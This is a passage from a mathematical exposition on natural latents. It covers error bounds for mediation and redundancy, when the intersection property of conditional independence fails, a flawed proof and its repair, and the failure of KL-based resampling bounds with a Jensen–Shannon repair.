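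Keeping ε1 and ε2 separate can halve the bound. In Wentworth and Lorell's example with two batches of 1,000 tosses, Λ is the coin's bias and Λ′ is the first batch's median. Mediation is exact and the first batch determines its own median, so the only error is the second batch's redundancy error of 0.058 bits. The paper's bound includes this error twice, giving 0.12 bits. Wentworth and Lorell leave proving the 0.058-bit bound as an exercise. A commenter solved it by noting that each branch of the diagram has its own redundancy error. The actual value of H(Λ′|Λ) is about 0.041 bits.

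### The same bound without diagrams

The direct proof starts by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that X1 resolves and a part that remains:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), and so at most ε1. To bound the other term, add X2 and apply the chain rule:

I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2) ≤ δ + H(Λ′|X2) ≤ δ + ε2.

The total is again δ + ε1 + ε2. This version makes it easier to see that the bound is loose where it replaces H(Λ′|Λ,X1) with H(Λ′|X1), which may be much larger. For the three witnesses, H(Λ′|Λ,X1) is 0.0023 bits and H(Λ′|X1) is 0.0114 bits. A proof that can bound the smaller term and its counterpart for X2 gets a total of 0.0147 bits, almost exactly the true value, instead of 0.0328.

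In general, none of the three terms in the bound can have a smaller coefficient. Suppose three independent alarms each go off one day in a thousand, so that each has an entropy of 0.0114 bits. X1 includes the first and second alarms, and X2 includes the first and third. Let Λ be a constant and let Λ′ include all three alarms. Then δ is the entropy of the shared alarm, and the two redundancy errors are the entropies of the alarms missing from X1 and X2. H(Λ′|Λ) is the entropy of all three alarms, or 0.0342 bits, which equals the bound.

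The paper states the theorem for any number of observed variables, but the proof uses only two. If Λ mediates between all of them to within δ, it also mediates between any two to within δ, so we can choose the pair with the smallest errors. A reader asked whether one observed variable would be enough, and Wentworth replied that the proof needs two branches. With only one, mediation would impose no condition, so Λ could be a constant and Λ′ could be X1 itself, however large its entropy.

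The error bound in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem stays the same however many variables are observed. They nevertheless remark that the bound is poor for 1,000 rolls of a biased die because it grows with the number of variables. That remark fits their earlier version, in which redundancy meant that any single roll could be dropped. Under the current definition, the difficulty is that one roll is far from enough to determine the bias. Their remedy of treating the rolls as two batches of 500 works under both definitions.

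### When the agents' predictions differ slightly

The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but all its entropies must be computed from the same distribution. If Alice and Bob supply the latents, they must therefore agree exactly on the probabilities of X1 and X2. In the comments, Wentworth says that the results aren't always robust when they agree only approximately. He adds that a version based on Solomonoff induction, which weights hypotheses by the length of the programs that generate them, doesn't have this problem.

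A rare event is enough to cause problems. Let X1 be a constant, and let X2 be a string of 1,000 bits that are all zero unless the event happens, in which case they are random. Alice gives the event a probability of one in a million, and Bob gives it one in a thousand. The KL divergence between their distributions is below 0.01 bits in either direction. Alice's latent is X2 itself, and its redundancy errors under her distribution are 0.0010 bits and zero. Bob's latent is a constant, which mediates exactly because X1 never varies.

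If the agents agreed exactly, Alice's latent would have at most 0.0010 bits of entropy given Bob's. Under Bob's distribution it has 1.01 bits, so the entropy bound fails. The best guess of Alice's latent from Bob's is still wrong only one time in a thousand, so this translation may be good enough in practice. But rarer events with longer strings can make the gap in entropy arbitrarily large.

### The version for weak redundancy

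Many latents contain details that no observation can settle, and for those H(Λ′|X1) is large. The March 2025 draft of Wentworth and Lorell's paper has a theorem for them, "Mediator Bottlenecks Redund", which needs only weak redundancy. For two observed variables, its premises are

I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ δ, I(Λ′;X2|X1) ≤ ε1 and I(Λ′;X1|X2) ≤ ε2,

together with the condition that Λ and Λ′ are independent given X1 and X2. The conclusion is

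I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ) ≤ δ + ε1 + ε2.

In words, once Λ is known, Λ′ says almost nothing more about the observed variables.

To prove this, first use the chain rule:

I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X2|Λ,X1).

For the last term, moving Λ to the other side of the semicolon gives

I(Λ′;X2|Λ,X1) ≤ I(Λ′;X2,Λ|X1) = I(Λ′;X2|X1) + I(Λ′;Λ|X1,X2) ≤ ε1 + 0.

The remaining term is at most δ + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2), as in the direct proof for strong redundancy. Repeating the previous step with X1 and X2 swapped gives I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2) ≤ ε2. The bounds add up to δ + ε1 + ε2.

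The theorem does not make Λ′ a function of Λ. If Alice appends an unrelated coin toss to her latent, all the premises still hold with the same errors, but Bob's latent can't reveal how that toss came out. Under the independence condition, the uncertainty about Λ′ splits exactly:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1,X2).

The theorem bounds the information about the observed variables. The last term is noise that even someone who saw both of them couldn't resolve.

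Bob can still produce a substitute for Alice's latent by drawing a random value from P(Λ′|Λ). The joint distribution of X1, X2 and this substitute differs from the joint distribution of X1, X2 and Λ′ by a KL divergence of at most δ + ε1 + ε2. The substitute is therefore almost as good for predicting the observed variables, although its value may differ from Alice's. *$500 Bounty Problem* asks for something stronger, a deterministic natural latent with nearly the same errors.

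### Why the latents must be independent given the observations

Suppose X1, X2 and Λ are independent fair bits, and let Λ′ be the XOR of X1 and Λ. Then Λ′ is independent of the pair (X1, X2), so both weak redundancy errors are zero. Λ mediates exactly, because X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. But Λ and Λ′ together determine X1, so I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ) = 1 bit.

With a k-bit message and a k-bit key, the error is k bits, so the theorem has no error bound without the independence condition. The condition fails here because Λ and Λ′ together determine X1, even though neither does alone.

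If the condition holds only approximately, with I(Λ;Λ′|X1,X2) ≤ η, the proof still works. It uses the condition twice, so the bound becomes δ + ε1 + ε2 + 2η. The third witness's report is an example, because he saw the coin itself and not just the other witnesses' reports. Given those reports, his still shares 0.0020 bits of information with the coin's result.

Strong redundancy implies that the condition holds approximately, because η is at most H(Λ′|X1,X2), which is at most the smaller of the two strong redundancy errors. The 2025 theorem therefore doesn't need the condition as a separate premise.

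In the two-agent case, Alice's model specifies how her latent depends on the observed variables, and Bob's does the same for his. Neither specifies how the two latents depend on each other given those variables. Wentworth and Lorell complete the joint distribution by assuming conditional independence, which Alice can ensure by drawing a fresh sample of her latent. Strong redundancy makes this assumption unnecessary, because the bound holds however the two latents are related.

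### The diagram proof of the weak version

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* proves the weak version with diagrams, as the worked example for its rules. With two observed variables and exact independence of the latents, the steps are:

1. Stitch the mediation diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 to the redundancy diagram X2 → X1 → Λ′. The shared variables are X1 and X2. The result is Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2, with an error of at most δ + ε1.
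2. Add an arrow from Λ to Λ′, then reverse X1 → Λ′. In the new diagram, X1 has the parents Λ and Λ′, while X2 has only Λ. Neither move adds error.
3. Do the same with the other redundancy diagram, X1 → X2 → Λ′. This gives a diagram in which X1 has only the parent Λ and X2 has both, with an error of at most δ + ε2.
4. Combine the two diagrams by the Frankenstein rule in the order Λ, Λ′, X1, X2. Take the parents of X1 from the diagram in step 3 and those of X2 from the diagram in step 2. Now Λ is the only parent of Λ′, X1 and X2. The error is at most 2δ + ε1 + ε2.
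5. Add an arrow from X1 to X2 and merge them into one node. The result is Λ′ ← Λ → (X1,X2), whose error is I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ).

The running total after step 5 is 2δ + ε1 + ε2, which is one δ more than in the direct proof. Both stitched diagrams use the mediation diagram, so the total counts its error twice. But adding the arrow from X1 to X2 in step 5 lowers the error by exactly I(X1;X2|Λ), and subtracting this brings the total back to δ + ε1 + ε2. Someone who assumes that bookkeeping steps always leave the error unchanged will miss this reduction.

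The published proof uses one stitched diagram for each of the n observed variables, so the simple Frankenstein bound counts the mediation error n times. Grouping the variables into two large blocks before starting the proof avoids this, provided each block alone gives nearly all the available information about Λ′.

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents: The Math* was suspicious of the arrow from Λ to Λ′ in step 2 and asked whether the proof would give a stronger result without it. The proof needs the arrow because X1 has Λ as a parent, so X1 → Λ′ is covered only if Λ′ has the same parent. Reversing X1 → Λ′ without the added arrow would give Λ′ → X1 ← Λ → X2, a diagram in which the two latents are independent, but in the example with three witnesses they share 0.985 bits.

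### Why neither proof relies on intersection

Under the weak redundancy premises, Λ′ doesn't depend on X2 given X1, or on X1 given X2. Concluding that Λ′ depends on neither would be an intersection-like step, the same mistake as removing two parents because each makes the other unnecessary.

Neither the diagram proof of the weak version nor the proof for strong redundancy compares two parent sets and keeps only the parents they share. The first comes closest in step 4, where Λ′ stops being a parent of X1 and of X2. But for each of them, it copies a complete parent set, Λ alone, from a diagram where this set is already known to be enough. The proof for strong redundancy only attaches copies and marginalizes, so it doesn't combine parent sets.

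The direct proofs confirm this for both versions. They use only the chain rule and the nonnegativity of entropy and conditional mutual information. Both proofs hold for every distribution over finitely many values, including those with zero probabilities, so neither theorem depends on an unstated positivity condition that could fail when the errors are small.

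## Finding the steps that rely on intersection

Intersection is the rule that if X is independent of Z given Y, and independent of Y given Z, then X is independent of Y and Z together. In terms of errors, the premises bound I(X;Z|Y) and I(X;Y|Z), and the conclusion is about I(X;Y,Z).

The rule fails when X, Y and Z are copies of the same fair bit. Y and Z each determine X, so neither adds information about X once the other is known. Both premises therefore have zero error, but the conclusion has an error of 1 bit. For copies of a uniformly random k-bit string, the error is k bits.

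*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) surveys when the rule holds. If all three variables are bits, the premises can hold exactly while the conclusion is false only if Y and Z determine each other. Variables with more values can break the rule without meeting that condition. For example, suppose Y and Z each consist of the same coin toss plus its own independent random bit, and X is a noisy copy of the toss. Then both premises hold exactly and the conclusion is false, even though none of the three variables determines another.

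Boege also compares intersection with other ways to reach the same conclusion from two premises. Only contraction is safe.

| Premises | Name | Error of the conclusion, I(X;Y,Z) |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Y) and I(X;Z\|Y) | Contraction | Exactly the sum |
| I(X;Z\|Y) and I(X;Y\|Z) | Intersection | No bound: 1 bit for three copies of a bit |
| I(X;Y) and I(X;Z) | Composition | No bound: 1 bit for the XOR example |
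| I(X;Y) and I(X;Y\|Z) | None | No bound: 1 bit if X = Z and Y is an unrelated coin toss |

Exchanging Y and Z gives the remaining pairs. Adding a bound on either I(X;Y) or I(X;Z) repairs an intersection step, because the premises then include a contraction pair.

The chain rule shows what an intersection step leaves out:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z|Y) + I(X;Y|Z) + I(Y;Z) − I(Y;Z|X).

The first two terms are the premises' errors. The other two measure how much learning X reduces the dependence between Y and Z. Dropping the last term can only increase the total, so the conclusion's error is at most the sum of the premises' errors plus I(Y;Z). The step is safe if Y and Z are nearly independent. In proofs about natural latents, Y and Z are usually observed variables that share a lot of information, so this bound rarely helps.

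### Positive probabilities do not give a bound

Proofs often justify intersection by assuming that every combination of values has positive probability. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) notes that this assumption is sufficient for the exact rule, and that Dawid gave necessary and sufficient conditions in 1980. But the positivity assumption doesn't limit the error when the premises hold only approximately.

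Let Y be a fair bit, and let X and Z be separate copies of it, each wrong with probability p. Write h(p) for the entropy of a bit with probabilities p and 1 − p. X and Z are independent given Y, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0. The other two errors are

I(X;Y|Z) = h(2p(1 − p)) − h(p) and I(X;Y,Z) = 1 − h(p).

| p | I(X;Z\|Y) | I(X;Y\|Z) | I(X;Y,Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0595 | 0.919 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0094 | 0.989 |
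| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.99998 |

All eight combinations of values have positive probability in every row. As p goes to zero, the premises' errors also go to zero, but the conclusion's error approaches 1 bit. This rules out every uniform bound, including linear and square-root bounds.

*Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* proves that intersection has no linear error bound for strictly positive distributions, using a more elaborate example in which each variable consists of four bits. The paper also covers Markov networks, which are undirected graphs where a missing line between two variables means they are independent given all the others. Reading further independences from the graph relies on intersection, so the paper concludes that they have no error guarantee if the original independences are only approximate.

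With the coin and two witnesses who each err one time in a thousand, none of the three errors exceeds 0.0094 bits. A program that draws a line between two variables only when the error exceeds 0.01 bits would therefore draw none. Its graph would imply that all three variables are independent, although every pair shares at least 0.979 bits of information.

A fixed lower limit on the probabilities does help. Suppose P(y,z) ≥ c · P(y) · P(z) for every pair of values, and let

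s1 = √(0.347 · I(X;Z|Y)) and s2 = √(0.347 · I(X;Y|Z)).

Then the average total variation distance between P(x|y,z) and P(x) is at most s1 + (s1 + s2)/c. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

The proof starts from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the square root of KL divergence. Averaged over pairs (y,z) drawn from their joint distribution, P(x|y,z) is within s1 of P(x|y) and within s2 of P(x|z), so these two are within s1 + s2 of each other. Drawing y and z independently can increase this average distance by a factor of at most 1/c, and averaging P(x|z) over z then gives P(x).

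With c = 0.5 and premise errors of 0.0001 bits each, the distance is at most 0.029. For the noisy copies with p = 0.01, however, c is only 0.02 and the bound exceeds 1, which is useless because total variation is never more than 1. A proof that relies on positivity must therefore include a lower bound on the probabilities.

### The common part of two variables

When the premises hold exactly, X can depend on Y and Z only through their common part, even without a positivity assumption. The common part is the most detailed variable that can be computed from Y alone and also from Z alone. The concept comes from the information theorists Gács and Körner.

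The common part, K, comes from a graph that has a point for each value of Y and each value of Z, and a line between y and z if the two can occur together. K records which connected piece contains the actual values. If Y and Z each consist of a shared coin toss and a private bit, the graph has two pieces, one for heads and one for tails, so K is the toss.

The theorem, known as the double Markov property, is that two exact premises imply I(X;Y,Z|K) = 0. As with exact weak redundancy, any y and z that can occur together satisfy

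P(x|y) = P(x|y,z) = P(x|z).

Two connected values therefore give the same prediction about X, and so do all the values in a connected piece. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) also proves this result.

If the whole graph is connected, K is constant and X must be independent of Y and Z. Exact intersection therefore doesn't require full positivity, as Boege points out. Enough pairs must be possible to connect the graph, but the rest can have probability zero.

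Y and Z can be strongly dependent even when the graph is connected. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) observes that two variables can be highly correlated and still have nothing explicitly in common. For example, suppose a dial has 1,024 equally likely positions. Y is the true position, and Z is either the same position or the next one, with equal probability. Y and Z have 9 bits of mutual information, but K is constant because a path of possible pairs runs all the way around the dial.

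The dial is also a counterexample to an approximate version of the theorem. Let X be 1 if Y is in the upper half of the dial and 0 otherwise. Y determines X, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0. Z leaves X uncertain at only two positions, so I(X;Y|Z) = 2/1,024 bits, or about 0.002. An approximate theorem would imply that X is nearly independent of Y and Z given the constant K, but I(X;Y,Z) is 1 bit. Adding positions to the dial makes the error in the premises as small as we like.

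The noisy copies fail for a similar reason. At p = 0, Y and Z are the same bit, K is that bit, and I(X;Y,Z|K) = 0. At any positive p, all four pairs of values of Y and Z can occur, so K is constant. The conclusion's error at p = 0.01 is therefore the full 0.919 bits.

The continuity of diagram errors doesn't help here, because the conclusion contains K, which changes abruptly when a probability stops being zero. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes the same discontinuity in K's entropy. It contrasts this with Wyner's common information, which is uniformly continuous and measures the least information a mediator must contain about the two variables.

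*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a more extreme example. X1 is a random string of a million bits, and X2 is a copy of it, except that with probability 2^−50 X2 is an unrelated random string. Every pair of strings is possible, so the common part is constant. But a latent equal to X1 contains a million bits of information about the observed variables, and its weak redundancy errors are only zero and about a billionth of a bit.

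### Weak redundancy has the same premises

If we replace X with a latent Λ, and Y and Z with the observed variables X1 and X2, the premises of intersection become the two weak redundancy conditions. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) makes this connection and concludes that a latent with zero redundancy errors can contain no more information about the observed variables than their common part does.

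That limit applies only to exact redundancy. For the witnesses who err one time in a thousand, the common part of the two reports is constant, yet the reports together contain 0.998 bits of information about the coin.

So a proof that starts from both redundancy diagrams already has the premises of an intersection step, and any later claim that Λ depends only on what X1 and X2 share needs checking. "What they share" can mean the common part only if the premises are exact. A constant common part doesn't rule out other deterministic latents, though. For instance, Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that a latent that copies X2 has only one nonzero error, H(X2|X1), which is 0.021 bits for these witnesses.

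### How to check a proof

Few proofs mention intersection by name, but a step that relies on it usually has at least one of these features:

1. A variable loses parents in a merger. Compare its parents in the new diagram with its parents in each original. If the new set is only the overlap of the old ones, and no original diagram had that set, the step needs another justification.

2. A factor cancels. For example, a proof may go from P(x|y) · P(y,z) ≈ P(x|z) · P(y,z) to P(x|y) ≈ P(x|z). If P(y,z) is tiny, both sides of the first equation are tiny too, however different the two predictions are. When the two witnesses disagree, their reports give the coin a 99.9% and a 0.1% chance of heads, but multiplied by the probability of that pair of reports, these differ by less than 0.001.

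3. The proof divides by a small probability or conditions on a rare value. The witnesses disagree 0.2% of the time. In those cases, the second report changes the prediction from the first by a KL divergence of 3.98 bits, although the average over all cases is only 0.0094 bits.

4. The proof treats predictions from different values as equal. Two values that often occur together may well give similar predictions, but a chain of such comparisons can pass through a pair that almost never occurs. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a proof later withdrawn because of an error elsewhere, equates distributions wherever their supports overlap at all. It derives this equality from exact optimality conditions. Approximate diagrams would not justify it.

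5. The merged diagrams have no common order. This can hide an intersection step even if every parent set comes unchanged from a valid diagram.

A step can have these features and still be correct. An author can justify it by deriving it from the chain rule and the fact that entropies and conditional mutual informations are never negative. The derivation also gives a linear error bound. *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models* reports a general constant of (2^n)! for independences derived by the four rules that leave out intersection, where n is the number of variables. This is already 40,320 for three variables, so it is better to calculate the constant from the actual derivation.

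One way to look for a counterexample is to replace the variables in the step with noisy copies of one bit, with p at one in a million. If the premises have tiny errors and the conclusion's error is close to 1 bit, the step has no uniform bound. Passing this test doesn't prove that the step has one, so the XOR example is worth trying as well.

Exact theorems from the literature need the same care. Boege proves that intersection holds if some variable G is independent of X and mediates between Y and Z. The proof uses an inequality that is valid when the intersection premises are exact, so it doesn't show what happens when they have errors. If G is also independent of X given Y and Z, the theorem for weak redundancy fills the gap:

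I(X;Y,Z) ≤ I(X;G) + I(Y;Z|G) + I(X;Z|Y) + I(X;Y|Z).

### A flawed proof and its repair

Suppose someone wants to show that any two weakly redundant latents, Λ and Λ′, contain nearly the same information about X1 and X2. Let the redundancy errors of Λ′ be

I(Λ′;X2|X1) ≤ ε1 and I(Λ′;X1|X2) ≤ ε2,

and assume that the latents are independent given X1 and X2. The proof claims that I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ) ≤ ε1 + ε2. It uses four diagrams, in all of which Λ has no parents.

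| Line | Parents of X1 | Parents of X2 | Parents of Λ′ | Claimed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Λ | Λ, X1 | Λ, X1 | ε1 |
| 2 | Λ | Λ, X1 | Λ, X2 | ε2 |
| 3 | Λ, Λ′ | Λ, X1 | Λ | ε1 |
| 4 | Λ | Λ, X1 | Λ | ε1 + ε2 |

Lines 1 and 2 follow from the two redundancy conditions. Line 3 reverses the covered arrow from X1 to Λ′ in line 1. Line 4 combines the parents of Λ′ from line 3 with the parents of X1 and X2 from line 2. Merging X1 and X2 into one node then gives Λ′ ← Λ → (X1,X2), which is the diagram for the claim.

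The claim is false. Let Λ be a constant, which is perfectly redundant, and let Λ′ be the coin, whose witnesses are wrong one time in a thousand. The proof gives a bound of 0.019 bits, but the actual error is 0.998 bits.

Line 4 is the mistake, because lines 2 and 3 have no common order. Line 3 has an arrow from Λ′ to X1, so Λ′ comes before X1. In line 2, the arrows run from X1 to X2 and from X2 to Λ′, so Λ′ comes after X1. The parent sets are another warning sign, because the redundancy conditions allow Λ′ to have the parents Λ and X1, or Λ and X2, and line 4 keeps only the overlap, Λ.

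To repair the proof, we need a version of line 2 in which Λ′ comes before X1 and X2. We would have to reverse the arrow from X2 to Λ′, but X1 is a parent of X2 and not of Λ′. Adding an arrow from X1 to Λ′ would make the diagram complete and therefore useless. The reversal works without that arrow only if we can drop X1 as a parent of X2, which we can if Λ mediates between X1 and X2.

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives the repaired proof, which adds mediation as a premise, as its worked example. If the mediation error is δ, the correct bound is δ + ε1 + ε2. For the constant latent, δ is the 0.979 bits that the two reports share, and the bound is 0.998 bits, which equals the actual error.

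## Resampling a latent and making it deterministic

The theorem that any mediator determines any redundant latent requires strong redundancy, and many latents satisfy only weak redundancy. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that the difference hardly matters. They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors larger by at most a constant factor.

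The deterministic latent may be a different variable from the stochastic one. Suppose Λ has the errors

δ = I(X1;X2|Λ), ε1 = I(Λ;X2|X1) and ε2 = I(Λ;X1|X2).

The conjecture is that some latent Γ then satisfies

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C · (δ + ε1 + ε2),

where the constant C is the same for every distribution.

Lorell proved this in August 2026, about ten months after he and Wentworth withdrew an earlier proof. The earlier proof failed at a step called resampling, which has no uniform bound in KL divergence, even though it looks as harmless as any of the diagram rules.

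### The exact proof and the step that fails

Suppose all three errors of Λ are zero. Weak redundancy then holds exactly, so P(Λ|x1) = P(Λ|x1,x2) = P(Λ|x2) for every pair of values that can occur. Let Γ be the distribution P(Λ|x1) itself, so that two values of X1 give the same Γ whenever they give the same distribution over Λ.

1. X1 determines Γ by definition. X2 determines it too, because P(Λ|x2) is the same distribution. So H(Γ|X1) = H(Γ|X2) = 0.
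2. For someone who knows Γ, learning X1 doesn't change the distribution of Λ. So I(X1;Λ|Γ) = 0.
3. Γ mediates, because I(X1;X2|Γ) ≤ I(X1;Λ|Γ) + I(X1;X2|Λ,Γ) ≤ 0 + I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* describes the distribution in this situation as made of blocks. Each value of X1 and each value of X2 belongs to only one block, X1 and X2 are independent within each block, and the block's label is the deterministic latent.

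Line 1 fails as soon as the errors are positive, because P(Λ|x1) and P(Λ|x2) are then only approximately equal. Two distributions that differ in the tenth decimal place are still different values of Γ.

In the earlier example of a coin with an unknown bias, let X1 and X2 be the numbers of heads in two batches of 1,000 tosses. The bias is a stochastic natural latent with no mediation error and redundancy errors of about half a bit each. Each possible number of heads gives a slightly different distribution over the bias, so Γ is the number of heads in the first batch. Given only the second batch, about 6 bits of uncertainty about Γ remain. With longer batches, the bias's redundancy errors stay near half a bit, while the uncertainty about Γ grows by one bit each time the number of tosses quadruples.

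Rounding helps with redundancy but harms mediation. If we keep only the first binary digit of the bias, either batch determines that digit to within about 0.04 bits, but the two batches still share about 2.9 bits of information given that digit. To prove the conjecture, we have to find a good compromise for every distribution, including those with no natural scale for rounding.

### Resampling

To resample a latent from X1, discard its value and draw a new one, Λ*, from P(Λ|X1), ignoring X2. The new joint distribution is

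Q = P(X1,X2) · P(Λ|X1).

The new latent satisfies the diagram X2 → X1 → Λ* exactly, because X2 isn't used to sample it. A proof can then use one exact redundancy condition, provided the other two errors haven't grown much.

If both redundancy conditions hold exactly, resampling changes nothing, because P(Λ|X1) is already the distribution of Λ given both observed variables. If the errors are small, resampling should change little. The example of the coin and its two witnesses, who each err one time in ten, fits this expectation. In that example, Λ* is a copy of the first witness's report, flipped with probability 0.1.

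| Error in bits | Coin | Resampled coin |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy, X2 → X1 → Λ | 0.211 | 0 |
| Redundancy, X1 → X2 → Λ | 0.211 | 0.333 |
| Mediation, X1 ← Λ → X2 | 0 | 0.122 |

The remaining redundancy error grows by a factor of 1.58. If the witnesses err one time in a thousand, the factor is 1.92, and it approaches 2 as they become more reliable.

### The claimed bound

Wentworth and Lorell's August 2025 post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed that whenever both redundancy errors are at most ε and every combination of values has positive probability, the resampled latent's remaining redundancy error is at most 9ε. The post draws the new latent from X2, so what follows swaps X1 and X2. The proof has three steps.

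First, it scales the errors down by replacing Λ with a latent that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise blank. A blank contains no information about X1 or X2, so every redundancy error, before and after resampling, is multiplied by p. If a distribution violated the bound, another with arbitrarily small errors would violate it by the same factor. It therefore seems enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.

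Second, the proof replaces KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√P − √Q)², which is the squared Euclidean distance between the vectors of square roots. When two distributions are nearly equal, their KL divergence in nats is about twice this distance.

Third, it uses the triangle inequality to add up the distances. Each of the three distances is at most √(ε/2), so the distance from start to end is at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring this gives 9ε/2, and doubling that to return to KL divergence gives 9ε.

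The first and third steps are correct, but the second is not. Jeremy Gillen explained the mistake, which he and Alfred Harwood had found, in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* in October 2025. The approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1 for each outcome, and scaling multiplies both probabilities by p, which doesn't change their ratio. If an outcome is a million times likelier under one distribution than under the other, its KL contribution is about 6.4 times what the approximation gives, however small p is. This discrepancy grows without limit as the ratio does.

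Wentworth and Lorell's computer search had supported the false theorem. The worst case it found had a resampled error of about four times the sum of the two original errors, within the claimed limit of 4.5 times. They had also found cases that broke the bound, but attributed them to rounding errors. Gillen at first assumed the same and spent a full day looking for the fault in his code. He and Harwood then recomputed their example with arbitrary-precision software, and the violation remained.

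In that example, the resampled error is more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors. Wentworth and Lorell checked it and pushed its parameters further, with some probabilities as small as 10^−90 and 10^−91 and another parameter, r, at 20 million. In this family, raising r increases the violation without limit. The theorem still fails when mediation is added as a premise. Gillen and Harwood had an example where the resampled error was more than 9.77 times the largest of the three original errors, or 3.39 times their sum, and soon afterwards one where the ratio goes to infinity.

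### Lost messages

A simpler distribution shows where the error comes from. An office sends a one-word message on a small fraction 2a of days, and half of those messages get lost. X1 is what the office sends and X2 is what arrives, and both are blank on the other days. Λ is a copy of X2.

This is a very good latent. It mediates exactly, and X2 determines it. Its only nonzero error is ε1 = H(X2|X1) = 2a bits, because on days when the office sends something, X1 does not determine whether the message arrives.

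Now resample from X1. On each day with a message, a fresh coin toss decides whether Λ* contains it. Half of the time when the real message was lost, Λ* contains it anyway. Someone who sees a blank X2 considers this extremely unlikely, so each such case costs about log(1/a) bits. For small a, the new redundancy error is

I(Λ*;X1|X2) ≈ (a/2) · (log(1/a) + 0.44).

| a | New error divided by ε1 |
|---|---|
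| 0.001 | 2.6 |
| 10^−6 | 5.1 |
| 10^−12 | 10.1 |
| 10^−90 | 74.9 |

The third row already violates the claimed bound of 9ε. The mediation error rises from zero to equal the redundancy error. Some combinations of values have probability zero here, which the theorem does not allow, but giving each of them a small enough positive probability changes the errors by an arbitrarily small amount.

The growth is slow when only one message is possible. If the message is a random string of k bits, ε1 is still 2a, because only one yes-or-no question remains open given X1. But Λ* can now contain a long string that is unpredictable from a blank X2, which adds a further ak/2 to the new error. With a = 0.0001 and k = 10,000, resampling turns an error of 0.0002 bits into 0.5007 bits. Making a smaller and k proportionally larger keeps the new error at about half a bit while ε1 goes to zero. Resampling therefore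 has no uniform bound in KL divergence, even for a latent that mediates exactly.

The continuity argument for exact rules still guarantees some bound for any fixed number of values, but here the bound gets worse as that number increases.

In this example, resampling from X2 would have done no harm, because Λ is already a copy of X2. But choosing the better side doesn't work in general. If a second, independent office sends messages in the opposite direction, and Λ records what arrives at both ends, then resampling from either side fails for one of the two channels.

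### Which distribution takes the average

Something close to the original claim is true in KL divergence. Alongside Q, define

S = P(X1,X2) · P(Λ|X2) and R = P(X1,X2) · Q(Λ|X2).

S is the distribution we would get by resampling the original latent from X2. R is the distribution we get by resampling the original latent from X1, then resampling the new latent from X2. The original redundancy errors are KL(P ‖ Q) = ε1 and KL(P ‖ S) = ε2, and the resampled latent's remaining redundancy error is KL(Q ‖ R).

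While looking for a repair, Wentworth and Lorell proved that

KL(P ‖ R) ≤ ε1 + ε2.

The proof uses the fact that P and S give X2 and Λ the same joint distribution, and that the ratio of S to R depends only on those two variables. Therefore KL(P ‖ R) = KL(P ‖ S) + KL(S ‖ R). The last term compares the joint distribution of X2 and Λ under P with that under Q, so it is at most KL(P ‖ Q), because marginalizing cannot increase KL divergence. A numerical counterexample shows that a similar inequality does not hold for every pair of diagrams.

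The inequality bounds KL(P ‖ R), but the proof needed a bound on KL(Q ‖ R), which averages over Q. The premises are averages over P, so they barely constrain outcomes that are rare under P but common under Q. A lost message that still appears in Λ* is such an outcome. It has probability zero under P, so it adds nothing to KL(P ‖ R), but it accounts for nearly all of KL(Q ‖ R). A commenter on the later repair gave the same explanation.

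### The Jensen–Shannon repair

Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proves a version of the theorem with a different measure of error. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their midpoint, M = (U + V)/2:

JS(U ‖ V) = ½ KL(U ‖ M) + ½ KL(V ‖ M).

If a fair coin toss decides whether a sample is drawn from U or V, JS is the number of bits of information the sample gives, on average, about the toss, so it never exceeds 1. *Jensen–Shannon divergence and the variation distance* traces JS to a 1969 paper by Sibson, who called it the information radius.

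The proof works because JS is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which distribution we average over, and because its square root obeys the triangle inequality, which KL divergence doesn't. We write d(U,V) for √JS(U ‖ V) and now use ε1, ε2 and δ for the JS errors of the original latent, so d(P,Q) = √ε1 and d(P,S) = √ε2.

1. P(Λ|X1) and P(Λ|X2) are both close to P(Λ|X1,X2), and hence to each other: d(Q,S) ≤ √ε1 + √ε2.
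2. S and R differ only in the joint distribution of X2 and Λ, which S takes from P and R takes from Q. Marginalizing never increases JS, so d(S,R) ≤ d(P,Q) = √ε1.
3. Together, d(Q,R) ≤ 2√ε1 + √ε2.

The square of d(Q,R) is the resampled latent's remaining redundancy error. A similar path bounds the mediation error. It goes from Q to P, from P to its mediation product P(Λ) · P(X1|Λ) · P(X2|Λ), and from there to the same product for the resampled latent, with lengths of at most √ε1, √δ and √ε1. So the JS errors after resampling are

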